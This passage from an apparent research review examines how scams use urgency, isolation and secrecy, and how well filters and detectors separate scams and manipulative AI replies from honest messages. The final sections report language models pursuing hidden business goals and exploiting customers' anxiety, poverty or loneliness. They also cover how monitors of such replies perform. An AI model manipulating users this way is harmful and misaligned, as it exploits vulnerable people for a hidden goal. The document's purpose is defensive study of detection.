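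Often, no single company can see the whole conversation. The dating platform may see only some small talk and a suggestion to move elsewhere, and the company that runs an encrypted app generally can't read what follows. A monitor on the target's own phone could follow the conversation even after a manager took over the scammer's account, because the handover doesn't necessarily interrupt the thread.

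From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily at work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from pasted chat histories. A monitor at the AI company would therefore read a lot of affectionate small talk. Insiders said the money stage was too important to automate, so the messages that pressure victims might come from a senior worker who never pastes them into a chatbot.

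Gressel and colleagues found that commercial content filters missed such conversations, and proposed looking for a pattern over time, such as fast-growing intimacy followed by a turn to money. This method would use the long stretch without markers. It would also depend on detecting the turn to money, which happens at about the time the junior worker hands over the account.

These gaps matter less when a chatbot manipulates its own user. A chatbot has no senior colleague to take over the conversation and usually can't move it to a second app, so the company running the chatbot can read the friendly messages and the pressure in the same log. But a chatbot could still be as patient as a scammer, and a marker-based monitor would find very little to flag in a log of praise, apologies and reminders that the choice is the user's.

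## What recorded scam conversations contain

Asyalı and colleagues found urgency in scam manuals but no instructions to isolate targets or ask them for secrecy. Records of what scammers wrote and said contain all three markers, though often in a polite form that a monitor could easily miss.

Elisabeth Carter, a criminologist and forensic linguist at Kingston University, has done some of the closest readings of recorded scam conversations. She uses discourse analysis, going through an exchange line by line to work out how each message affects the person receiving it. This method can show how a tactic works in a conversation, but not how common it is.

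### One romance fraud, message by message

In a romance fraud, unlike a romance-baiting scam, a pretend partner asks the victim for money directly, often as a loan or as help in an emergency. *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (Carter, 2021) examines a single case. Carter's shorter account, *Inside Romance Frauds*, reproduces some of the WhatsApp messages that "Mandy", who lost £60,000, exchanged over six months with "Avery", a man calling himself a boxing promoter.

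Avery first described boxing as a business that requires large payments before it makes any profit. Nine days later he asked for £6,000. He said he was at a port, the fee for clearing some goods had gone up, and he had 48 hours to pay before a penalty applied. The deadline was false, but Avery presented it as something he hadn't chosen, and many legitimate bills carry a late fee.

One evening he wrote that the stress was making him ill, and that a woman who loved him would do what she could. The next morning Mandy agreed to send £50,000, but told him she was taking a huge risk. She apparently had the night to think about it, and that didn't protect her.

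The isolation is easier to see. Mandy told her family and friends about the money, then told Avery that they were horrified and that he wouldn't get another penny. Two minutes later, he replied that friends are jealous and people who listen to them end up alone. Two days after that, he described himself as the only man who loved her. Carter also found that Avery urged secrecy, presenting it as a way to protect the relationship and Mandy's happiness.

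Avery's most obvious attempt to isolate Mandy came right after a check, as in the phone call that Ho and colleagues invented. But he also claimed to have warned her about jealous friends many times before. If he had, a monitor could have flagged him before her family objected. We can't tell from a single case whether isolation more often comes before or after a check.

### Secrecy and isolation without a demand

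Carter's book *The Language of Romance Crimes* is broader, with 71 extracts from 30 cases. Victims supplied most of the material. The cases that ended in sextortion (threats to publish intimate images) came from public sources, because victims seldom report them. Carter chose the extracts as representative moments, so counting them would be a poor way to measure frequency. The full conversations could be very long. One victim and fraudster interacted more than 88,000 times in eleven months.

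A fairly simple rule could flag an open demand such as "Don't tell your sister about this." Some of the fraudsters in the book encouraged secrecy without demanding it. One mentioned that he hadn't told his own mother and sister about a contract. Carter reads this as making secrecy look normal before the fraudster needed it from the victim. Another described a talk with his cousin and added in passing that he and the victim didn't want people to meddle. The same message asked the victim to share happy news with her mother, so a monitor looking for a ban on telling people would find the opposite.

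Isolation can be just as indirect. When one victim asked why the fraudster always wanted money, he answered that she was the only person he trusted with his life. This doesn't stop her from talking to others, but it makes her feel that nobody else can help him.

Some fraudsters avoided a check by asking for more time, the opposite of the urgency a monitor might be built to detect. When "Robert" wanted a video call, which might have exposed "Irene" as a fraud, she said that her last relationship had hurt her and that she didn't want to go too fast. Robert said that was fine.

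Carter's readings are convincing partly because she knows how the conversations ended. Many honest people also keep a contract from their mother or put off a video call, and in the first week a monitor couldn't distinguish them from scammers. A monitor sensitive enough to catch these lines would probably flag many real couples.

The open forms also appear in the book, but mostly towards the end of a fraud. After one victim stopped cooperating, the fraudster gave her three days to find the money and threatened to burn down her house and post an intimate video. Almost any monitor could flag that message, but the victim would hardly need a warning by then.

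### Calm callers and angry ones

In *Confirm Not Command* (2023), Carter studied phone calls between fraudsters and victims. She found that the fraudsters won compliance without alarming their victims. They built a relationship, groomed the victim, and created the expectation that the victim would follow through. They copied the norms of ordinary conversation so closely that the situation became, in her words, "indistinguishable from safety". She argues that public advice about fraud needs to change, since people can't act on a warning sign they have no reason to notice.

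Other phone scammers do try to alarm people. Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, collected 341 transcripts from YouTube, about 90 hours of calls. Scam baiters are people who pretend to be victims in order to waste scammers' time, and many of them publish the recordings. Nearly all the calls belonged to four types:

- social security number scams, in which a supposed official links the victim's number to serious crimes (138 calls)
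- refund scams, often about a suspicious order on a shopping account (110)
- technical support scams (63)
- reward and gift card scams (25)

The researchers wanted to know whether the scammers followed scripts. They first used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into themes. They then used hidden Markov models, which represent a conversation as a series of unobserved stages, to infer those stages from the order of the themes. For three of the four scam types, the models recovered the same outline: a greeting, an explanation of a problem, instructions, and an attempt to take money. The model for reward scams was less clear, probably because it was trained on so few transcripts.

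To check the models' stages, three of the researchers labelled one transcript of each type by hand. Their labels agreed moderately with the models' for the three larger groups (Cohen's kappa of 0.52 to 0.61) and weakly for reward scams (0.28). Four transcripts are a small sample, but the stages also matched what the researchers had noticed when they read the calls.

An honest company calling about a refund could follow the same script as a scammer: greet the customer, explain the problem, give instructions and deal with the money. Because the models were trained only on scams, their output can suggest how far a scam has progressed but can't show whether a call is a scam.

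Wood and colleagues also ran a program that estimates emotion from the words in a transcript. Overall, the scammers scored as less emotional than the scam baiters. The researchers suggest that a calm manner suits someone posing as an official or a company employee. This is some evidence against monitors that look for emotional wording, but it is limited in two ways. The baiters were often overacting for an audience, which might have made almost anyone seem calm by comparison, and the program did not measure tone of voice.

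Scammers expressed little anger, and in the social security number scams it was concentrated where they introduced the supposed case and explained the procedure. In many of the angry lines, the scammer ordered the victim not to interrupt. In others, the scammer threatened to send the police. Forbidding interruptions stops the victim from checking the story by asking questions, a tactic that urgency, isolation and secrecy don't quite cover.

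In these calls, the scammer also created urgency openly, by offering a quick way out that the victim had to accept immediately and demanding a decision before the call ended. Support scammers were more likely to be polite and build rapport. The accounts of Carter's callers and the angry officials are therefore compatible. A caller who claims to be investigating a crime can frighten people without undermining the story, but one who claims to be helping them probably can't.

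### Landlords who offer a viewing

Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson (2019), in *The gift of the gab*, collected scam conversations by posing as tenants. Over three weeks in early 2014, they collected 2,112 Craigslist adverts for rooms and flats in 27 UK cities. They replied to the suspicious ones and had 44 conversations with what they believe were 21 scammers, who sent 183 emails. When a scammer first asked for money, the researchers sent two hesitant replies and then a refusal, which gave the scammer up to three emails to persuade them.

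The researchers coded every email for ten known persuasion techniques and two of their own. One of these additions, "establishing credibility", was the most common technique and appeared in 54% of emails. For example, a scammer might offer the contact details of a previous tenant. "Commitment and consistency" was almost as common. It means getting someone to take a first step so that they feel bound to take the next. Attempts to be liked appeared in 47% of emails, appeals to authority in 42%, and scarcity, which included time pressure, in 31%.

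The scammers were not especially good at any of this. They could adapt, for example by offering a bank transfer when a tenant disliked the first payment method, and they asked many of the questions a landlord would ask. But 98% of the conversations contained more than one spelling or grammar mistake. Some scammers called a tenant by the wrong name, and one signed off with a different name than she had started with. They answered all of a tenant's outstanding questions in only 39% of emails. Van Der Zee and colleagues compare them to sales staff who have learned a script and a few ways to handle objections.

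Bad spelling is a surface feature that was a useful clue to a scam in 2014. Scammers can now remove it with a chatbot, as the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed did every day.

The way the scammers handled viewings would be harder to disguise. A viewing would have exposed all of these scams, yet only 9% of the scammers ignored the request for one. In 70% of conversations the scammer mentioned a possible viewing, usually with a reason it couldn't happen yet, such as living abroad. In 20% the scammer proposed a day and time, but only if the tenant paid first.

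The scammers kept people from checking the flat before they paid, as the argument for structural markers predicts. They did this by offering a viewing only after payment, which required neither isolation nor secrecy. A monitor would have to detect the order of events, because an offer of a viewing looks like an invitation to check.

### Counting the markers

Few studies count the markers in scam messages, and those that do rarely count all three. Linguists at the Aston Institute for Forensic Linguistics analysed 155 scam texts and emails for Visa's *Fraudulese* (2022) and sorted their contents into 16 kinds of statement. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) labels 35,340 scammer turns from 5,645 voice-phishing calls in Chinese. A language model wrote those calls, so they are useful only as a contrast with the real messages.

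| Material | Urgency | Isolation | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental-scam emails (Van Der Zee and colleagues) | 31% of emails, 70% of conversations | No category | Judged not applicable |
| Short scam texts and emails (Visa) | 25% of messages | No category | Among the rarest of 16 kinds of statement |
| Invented voice-phishing calls (Lee and colleagues) | 27% of scammer turns, in a category that also covers fear and promised benefits | 1.4% of scammer turns | Not a separate tactic |

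As the first row shows, most of the rental conversations contained urgency somewhere, but more than two-thirds of the individual emails had none, so a monitor that read one email at a time would usually have found none. These figures use a broad definition of urgency that includes phrases such as "as soon as possible" and mentions of rival tenants, as well as actual deadlines.

Studies that define a tactic more broadly find it more often. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) found "distraction", a broader category than urgency, in 171 of 200 phishing emails. Van Der Zee and colleagues defined distraction more narrowly and found it in under 2% of theirs.

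The gaps in the table partly reflect what researchers chose to look for. Several of their coding schemes build on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, which include scarcity but not isolation or secrecy. *PsyScam* (2025) and *PreScam* (2026), two benchmarks of real-world scams, use schemes that also lack these categories. Even if a scammer told every victim to stay away from their family, a researcher using one of these schemes would have no category for recording it.

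The Aston linguists checked for requests for secrecy but rarely found them. They point out that earlier research had listed such requests among the common strategies of written fraud, and suggest that the results differ because those studies looked at longer frauds, such as romance fraud, whereas a fake delivery text only has to get someone to tap a link. That fits the idea that a scammer needs secrecy mainly when the target will have time to talk to somebody before paying.

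Three-quarters of such messages contained no urgency statement, although urgency should matter more in them. Some may have hurried people anyway, as a text about unusual activity on a bank account can do without mentioning time. Some problem of this sort was stated in 72% of the messages.

Lee and colleagues defined isolation in the invented calls as cutting the victim off from family, bank or police. They found it in 496 turns, so at most about 9% of the calls contained it. This low figure may reflect the model that wrote the calls more than real voice phishing, but a detector trained on the calls would still have very few examples of isolation.

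### Who gets recorded

Many of these collections record real scammers talking to fake victims. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes two more of this kind, one with 254 email conversations and one with 57. Wood and colleagues warn that scam baiters divert the later parts of a call from their usual course, and that they edit and select what they publish. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) notes that baiters also favour scams short enough to make good videos.

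To study longer scams, Spokoyny and colleagues built a system in which a language model plays the victim. In one 28-day conversation, the scammer began by complimenting the victim's posts on social media. After five days, the scammer suggested moving to WhatsApp or Telegram, and later asked in passing whether the victim had heard of Bitcoin. On day 12, the scammer pushed the victim to install a trading app. When the victim stalled, the scammer wrote, "I'm very worried about you".

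A pretend victim has no real relatives who might see the messages and object. If scammers isolate people mostly in response to an objection, as Avery did, these conversations will contain less isolation than conversations with real victims. Researchers could test this with the system built by Spokoyny and colleagues, which lets them insert obstacles into a conversation. They could have half of the pretend victims say that a brother thinks it's a fraud, and compare the scammers' replies between the two groups.

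Conversations collected from real victims have a different bias. Carter cites an estimate that only 15% of victims report the fraud, and most of her material comes from people who had realised what was happening and were willing to share their messages. Researchers are therefore least likely to see the frauds in which secrecy worked best. Attempts that failed on the first day are probably scarce too, since few people would think to keep the messages.

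The most serious gap for judging a detector is the lack of honest conversations. The frequency of urgency in scams is at best a rough guide to the true positive rate, and it can't be used to estimate the false positive rate. The Aston linguists write that a comparison with genuine messages would be extremely valuable. Van Der Zee and colleagues had some material for one, because 52 of the suspicious adverts they answered turned out to be genuine, but they apologised to those advertisers and coded only the scammers' emails. A real landlord with several interested tenants might well tell them to hurry, and if real landlords do so in 31% of their emails too, urgency doesn't help distinguish them from scammers.

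## How well scam detectors tell scams from ordinary messages

Collections of recorded scams lack honest messages for comparison, but some studies of emails include them. In those studies, scams and honest emails seem to differ modestly in urgency.

### Urgency in phishing and genuine emails

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get passwords or other sensitive information. In *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues*, Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues (2015) had five experts rate 25 phishing and 25 genuine emails on 13 cues taken from earlier studies. The experts scored the statement "This email is urgent" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Phishing emails averaged 2.98 and genuine ones 2.44. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.012) because the researchers used a strict threshold of 0.004 to account for testing 13 cues at once.

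If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, these averages and their spreads imply an AUROC of about 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The same calculation gives about 87% for whether the email is personalised, 89% for whether it seems to come from the claimed sender, and over 99% for whether its links look legitimate. The last two figures overstate how useful those cues are, since an expert who thinks a link is fake has more or less decided that the email is phishing. Personalisation is a fairer comparison, though scammers can now personalise emails cheaply with a language model.

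The experts rated how urgent each email was, not whether its deadline was real, so an email about a real bill due on Friday could score as high as one about an invented penalty. A detector that could check deadlines might do better than 70%.

Urgency may also confuse people. Parsons and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 59 students, who hadn't been told it was about phishing, sorted the same 50 emails. The students handled only 42% of the urgent ones correctly, by keeping a genuine email or deleting a phishing one. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people judged invented workplace emails. Each additional phishing-like signal in a legitimate email cut the odds of a correct answer by about 32%, while more signals made phishing emails easier to recognise. A detector that simply counted warning signs would face the same trade-off.

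*A Two-Stage Deep Learning Framework for AI-Driven Phishing Email Detection* (2025) reports that scarcity, authority and social proof pointed to phishing, while likeability and reciprocation (doing a favour before asking for one) were more common in legitimate emails. But OpenAI's GPT-o1 wrote all 2,995 phishing emails, for a dataset designed around these principles. The result may reflect how one model writes phishing on request more than what criminals send.

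None of these studies covers isolation or secrecy, so how often honest messages contain those two markers remains unknown.

### Filters made for other harms

Gressel and colleagues tested three general content filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Developers use them to catch content such as hate speech, harassment and, in Llama Guard's case, some kinds of crime. None is a dedicated scam detector. The researchers couldn't ethically send real romance-baiting messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each kind. They counted a dialogue as flagged if any message in it triggered the filter.

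| Dialogues (250 of each kind) | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI Moderation | Flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Regular chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues then checked what had triggered the flags. Every flag on the romance-baiting dialogues was spurious. OpenAI's filter, for example, had flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. So none of the three filters detected any of these scams.

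The 18.8% may mostly be due to the length of the romance-baiting dialogues, which each covered seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. A detector that wrongly flagged only about one in 1,350 harmless messages would produce that figure.

Llama Guard caught nearly all of the tax scams, which were written to be short, urgent and threatening. This doesn't show that detectors need urgency to find a scam, because the test can't separate the effect of urgency from that of threats. The two often occur together in real phishing as well. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) found threatening language in about 80% of the phishing emails that had urgency cues. Llama Guard also has categories for non-violent crimes and privacy, which an explicit scam can trigger without mentioning a deadline.

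The romance-baiting dialogues included only first contact and trust-building, so they can't show whether a filter would detect the later pressure to invest. The manuals studied by Asyalı and colleagues call for urgency at that later stage.

Filters also perform differently from version to version, so a score for one version may not hold for the next. *AI-in-the-Loop* tested three generations of Llama Guard and another safety model, MD-Judge, on scam conversations. MD-Judge did best, and the first Llama Guard did worst.

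### What one false alarm in 250 means

Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 0.4% of regular chats. Whether its flags would be useful depends on how common scams are. If one conversation in 1,000 is a tax scam and the rest are regular chats, a million conversations contain 1,000 scams, of which the filter flags 976. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,000 regular chats, which is 3,996. Precision is 976 / (976 + 3,996), or about 20%, so about four in five flags are false alarms.

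But the 0.4% comes from a single chat. With one false alarm in 250, a standard 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.2%. Precision changes a lot over that range:

| False positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.4% | 3,996 | 20% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 2.2% | 21,978 | 4% |

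So we can't tell from the test whether nearly all of the filter's flags would be right or nearly all would be wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

The true positive rate matters much less here. If the filter caught only 75.6% of the scams, as it did with e-commerce scams, precision would fall from 20% to 16%.

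### Detectors made for scams

In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), a team tested its own scam detector on 76 harmless conversations that resemble the ways scams begin, including wrong-number messages, approaches from real recruiters, genuine bank fraud alerts and relatives asking for help. The detector wrongly flagged five of them (6.6%), including a real family request for money, compared with 2.7% of generic harmless dialogues. With so few conversations, the true rate for the lookalikes could be anywhere from 2.8% to 14.5%, so they may be only slightly harder to classify than ordinary dialogue.

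Even the lower false positive rate, 2.7%, would be a problem in everyday use. If one in 1,000 messages were a scam, a detector with that rate could catch every scam and still be right about less than 4% of the messages it flagged.

Another approach is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a message is a scam, but results vary widely. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), commercial models recognised scam scenarios with 97% and 87% accuracy, though they still missed some. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, by asking a one-line question about texts that people had posted on Reddit. One model had a false positive rate of 60.2%, and the researchers judged none of the five good enough to deploy. The service hosting GPT-5 also rejected nearly 4% of the scam messages as inappropriate content. A more careful prompt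 might have helped, since this one included no definition of a scam and no examples.

Telling scams from ordinary calls is harder when the warning must come during the call. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested five language models on phone scams. During calls, the models caught 98% to 100% of the scams. Their precision was 95% to 100% when they read the whole call afterwards, but only 70% to 77% for most of them when they judged invented calls in progress. Early in a call, a genuine bank employee and an impostor may say much the same things.

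*Beyond Detection* (2026) had five models follow 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones turn by turn. Qwen2.5-7B raised no false alarms because it never intervened. Llama 3.1-8B intervened more often in legitimate conversations (32%) than in scams (24%). Another model did much better, intervening in half of the scams, always before the unsafe request, and in only one of the 60 legitimate conversations. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B are small, older models, so their failures don't show what the best current models can do.

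These scores also don't show what a model relied on. A language model that correctly flags a fake bank call may have reacted to the false deadline, the request for a passcode or a familiar opening line. To find out whether structural markers help, researchers would have to add or remove information about these markers and compare the results.

### Hints about structure and alerts about keywords

The closest thing to such a comparison is a small experiment with people. *Making Sense of Scams* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts that highlighted words common in scams with hints about how two speakers' messages fit together. The hints measure a kind of structure, but they don't directly concern urgency, isolation or secrecy.

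The researchers divided each dialogue into rounds, a message and its reply, and calculated four scores for each round:

- **Lexical alignment** is the number of content words that both messages use, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Syntactic alignment** does the same for grammatical relations.
- **Semantic alignment** compares the meanings of the two messages, using embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent meaning).
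- **Situation-model alignment** compares running averages of what each speaker has said so far. The average after round *t* is S(*t*) = αS(*t* − 1) + (1 − α)e(*t*), where e(*t*) is the embedding of the speaker's latest message and α sets how much earlier messages count.

They first applied the scores to 47 real scam conversations, using the last 40 rounds before the scammer made a money-related request. The lexical and syntactic scores stayed fairly level, while the other two fell over the last ten rounds. In one example, a scammer described at length how the United Nations was processing his retirement papers, and the victim replied only that everything sounded very positive. The scammer was still friendly, but the two were no longer really discussing the same thing.

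This first analysis included no honest conversations. A real soldier explaining paperwork might get the same polite reply as a scammer, so a falling score could just mean that one person has introduced a dull topic.

In the experiment, thirty participants judged dialogues from a set of ten scams and ten harmless conversations that closely matched the scams in topic, length and style. They read each dialogue round by round and could decide at any point.

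| Hint | Share of scams recognised | Precision | Approximate false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 53% |
| Keyword alerts | 67% | 59% | 47% |
| Lexical and syntactic scores | 77% | 62% | 47% |
| Semantic and situation-model scores | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| All four scores | 83% | 81% | 19% |

The last column follows from the other two if participants saw equal numbers of scam and harmless dialogues with each type of hint. On these figures, keyword alerts barely helped. Showing all four scores helped mainly because people wrongly accused far fewer honest speakers, which is the kind of improvement a detector most needs.

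However, none of the differences in precision or in the share of scams recognised was statistically significant. Mao and colleagues suggest that each participant may have judged too few dialogues per type of hint to show an effect. Confidence did differ significantly. When shown all four scores, participants felt sooner and more strongly that they had enough information to decide. If the gain in accuracy is due to chance, the hints would make people more confident without making them more accurate. Two of the four scores measure wording and grammar, so even the best result would support combining surface features with structure rather than using structure alone.

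*PreScam* tests whether models can tell when a scam is about to reach its final stage, such as asking for payment. It contains 11,573 scams from reports that people submitted to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. Models read the exchange so far and estimated the chance that the scammer's next move would begin that stage.

A baseline that used only the number of rounds so far reached an AUROC of 77.6%. The best model, a version of the language model BERT trained on the task, reached 83.4%, so reading the content improved on the baseline by about six percentage points. Four large language models with no training on the task scored below the baseline, at 63% to 70%. The benchmark contains no harmless conversations, so a false positive is a warning that comes too early in a real scam. With thresholds set to give a false positive rate of 10%, the methods gave their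 first warning between 1.3 and 2 turns before the final stage, on average.

*PreScam* also can't show how often scammers send messages without markers. It used a language model to turn each victim's report into a series of rounds, each of which had to contain at least one psychological technique. The model was told to merge any round without a technique into another or move it out of the main exchange. A scammer's "How was your day?" would therefore tend to disappear from the record, though the scam manuals and insiders' accounts suggest that such messages make up most of a romance-baiting conversation. The people reporting were also looking back on what they believed was a scam, so they were probably more likely to mention a threat than a week of small talk.

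### Scam detection on phones

Phone companies in South Korea now analyse live calls for signs of voice phishing, in which the caller impersonates a bank, an official or a relative. Because their detectors run on real calls, scams make up a realistic share of the calls they analyse, but the companies have published little about how often the detectors raise false alarms.

KT, a South Korean mobile carrier, launched its detector in January 2025. Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* reports that the detector flagged 1,528 calls as voice phishing over two months, with 90.3% accuracy. Of these calls, 392 either came from numbers on a police blacklist or involved someone impersonating prosecutors or police. If "accuracy" means the share of flags that were right, about 148 calls were false alarms. If only the 392 were scams, 26% of the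 flags were right. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* instead interprets the 90% as the share of actual scams that the detector identified, and points out that KT didn't disclose how often the detector flagged legitimate calls.

KT acknowledged false alarms on genuine calls about billing and payment collection. Such calls often mention a real deadline and a penalty for missing it, so honest urgency may have misled the detector. But KT didn't explain what triggered the warnings, and a mention of overdue money could have been enough.

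Later reports give larger figures, but they are no clearer. *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition* (Asia Business Daily) reports that KT analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 with 91.6% accuracy. *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* (Kim, 2026) reports 46.8 million calls for the year, about 3,000 scams prevented, and 97.2% accuracy in the last quarter.

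That accuracy is probably not the share of all calls that KT labelled correctly. An error rate of 2.8% on 46.8 million calls would mean about 1.3 million mistakes a year. If there were only 3,000 scams, or one call in 15,600, a detector that never flagged anything would be right more than 99.99% of the time. The real number of scams was probably higher, since KT counts only those it prevented. Still, if scams were anywhere near that rare, even the 0.4% false positive rate from the filter test would produce about 187,000 false alarms a year, and fewer than 2% of flagged calls would be scams.

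LG Uplus, another Korean carrier, trained its detector on real crime data from the police and the national forensic service. GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) reports 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, again without a false positive rate.

These companies also use information beyond the conversation itself. KT and LG Uplus compare callers' voices with those of reported criminals and try to detect synthetic speech. Samsung's detector analyses only calls with unknown numbers. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the company never uses its detector on calls with a user's contacts, and applies it only to calls that could be scams. In Google's messaging app, the detector also covers only conversations with people who aren't in the user's contacts.

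Choosing conversations in this way raises the base rate of scams. If one in 100 of the selected conversations were a scam, instead of one in 1,000, the filter in the worked example would have a precision of 71% instead of 20%. However, the detector stops checking conversations with a person once the user saves that person's number, as someone in a weeks-long online romance probably would. A monitor for chatbot messages can't select conversations in the same way, because the chatbot is never an unknown caller. It could still concentrate on conversations about money or health, where manipulation would do the most damage, although it isn't necessarily most common there.

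How precise a detector needs to be depends on what happens after it flags something. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a user whose phone warned him during a call that seemed to come from his bank. He hung up, opened his banking app and found no suspicious charge. If the warning had been wrong, he would have lost a few minutes. KT planned to share its alerts with K-Bank, an online bank, which could then suspend withdrawals. A false alarm there might stop someone from paying their rent.

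Google has also begun using a more capable model on some phones to look for romance-baiting scams in text messages, because their gradual manipulation doesn't "present typical warning signs". It hasn't published detection or false alarm rates for these scams.

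## How well detectors find manipulation written by AI models

Most scam detectors are tuned to text written by human scammers. Whether the same signs would reveal a manipulative AI model depends partly on whether models use the same tactics as people.

### Scams acted out by two models

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a scammer and another play the target. They ran 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese with eight models. The dialogues covered ten kinds of fraud, including fake investments and romance scams, and lasted ten turns at most. The scam succeeded in 4% to 5% of them.

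The researchers used a statistical model to sort the dialogues by topic, then decided by hand which tactics each topic involved. Topics that involved urgency covered 78% of the English dialogues and 51% of the Chinese ones. Attempts to move the target to a private channel were even more common, at 84% and 81%. Van Der Zee and colleagues found urgency in 70% of rental-scam conversations, which is close to the English figure. None of the ten tactics is a demand for secrecy, and the closest to isolation is the move to a private channel, which takes the target away from outside oversight.

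These figures probably reflect the prompts more than the models' own habits. The paper's sample prompt, for a fake customer-service agent, includes instructions to warn the target about a missed deadline and move them to another app. A model would use both tactics just by following those instructions. Because the researchers gave each dialogue a single topic, a dialogue could count as urgent without containing a deadline.

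In the one successful scam that the paper reproduces, the model used none of the three markers. The target asked to contact other clients of an investment platform. The scammer blocked this important check by saying that privacy policies ruled it out, and encouraged a small test deposit instead. The published dialogue contains no deadline, no attack on anyone who might advise the target and no request for silence.

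### Sales replies with a hidden goal

Jiang and colleagues' study of customer-service assistants is a harder test of surface features, because many of its harmless replies are also sales talk.

The researchers started with 540 invented two-option decisions, such as whether to pay for an independent inspection of a used car. They asked each of 15 models about each decision 20 times, and kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then wrote a system prompt that made the other option the business's goal. If the model changed its recommendation, the instruction was the likely reason.

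Each customer mentioned one circumstance: feeling anxious, being short of money, knowing little about the subject or having nobody to talk to. In a matching message, the customer said the opposite. Some instructions gave the assistant no goal, while others went as far as giving it a goal it had to hide. These variations produced 619,600 replies in total.

The nine open-source models pushed the goal option in 14% of replies without an instruction and in 54% with a plain instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 2% of replies under every instruction, so a model can refuse to pursue such a goal.

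Two language models labelled every reply as exploitative or not, based on whether it used the customer's circumstance as leverage. Two people read 300 of the replies to check the labels. They agreed with each other reasonably well (kappa = 0.69), and when they did, the models' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time.

In the main test, a detector had to separate exploitative replies from replies that pushed an option without exploiting the customer's circumstance. Jiang and colleagues balanced the two groups by scenario, circumstance and model, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. Their surface baseline counted words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to rarer ones. They compared it with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two fairly small language models that they trained on labelled replies.

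| Detector | AUROC, reply only | AUROC, customer's message and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| RoBERTa | 86.2% | 88.7% |
| DeBERTa | 86.7% | 90.6% |

Word choice carries some information, but the trained models used much more. Including the customer's message improved the trained models' results and slightly worsened the word counter's. This is expected in a balanced test, where the message is useful only to a detector that can relate it to the reply.

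Word counting did much better, at 83% to 86%, when the task was to pick out exploitative replies from all replies, including those that didn't push anything. A detector can therefore get a good score partly by recognising sales pitches. Recognising them would be of little use when monitoring a shop's website, where sales pitches are normal.

LLM judges with no training on the task did worse than the word counter. Three small judges scored about 54%, close to guessing. On an easier set without hidden goals, GPT-5.4-mini scored 67% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 64%. Language models may still be able to recognise exploitation, since two of them supplied the labels. Those two were larger than the three small judges and scored each reply sentence by sentence, whereas the judges answered one general question about each reply. A monitor's performance may depend heavily on how its designers phrase the question.

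### Structure, but not the three markers

Jiang and colleagues also ran a test similar to the copy-editor test for surface features. They had another language model, Phi-4, paraphrase the replies, and the trained detectors' AUROC fell from 86.7% to 85.4%. When they also banned the most telling phrases, such as "given your", it fell to 83.5%. Most of what the detectors had learned therefore still worked after the wording changed.

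A link between the customer's circumstance and the recommendation remained. This link is structural, but it is not one of the three markers (urgency, isolation and secrecy). A reply that pressures the customer to decide now or stop asking others counts as exploitation only if it uses the customer's circumstance to apply that pressure. An invented deadline unrelated to that circumstance would count as ordinary selling.

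A detector could score perfectly on this test and still miss some isolation. In one of the clearest cases of isolation in the study's data, an assistant talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery. The customer had said they felt calm, and the assistant made no use of that, so the reply wasn't exploitative under the study's definition.

Instead of using urgency, isolation or secrecy, assistants mostly offered anxious customers relief and told customers who were short of money that the purchase would save them money or was an investment. They came closest to isolation with customers who had nobody to talk to. In 44% to 46% of the sentences that exploited this, the assistant offered to be the one they could rely on. One assistant compared a $30-a-month support plan to having a friendly expert for customers with nobody nearby to ask. That doesn't cut anyone off from other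 people, though it could make a lonely customer less likely to look for other advice. Overall, having a goal did not make assistants exploit loneliness more than its opposite.

On replies from the open-source models, DeBERTa missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative ones when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% when the customer had said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because kind replies also mention the customer's worries, so they share much of their wording with exploitative ones. Detectors trained on three of the four circumstances and tested on the other reached 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same amount of data from all four.

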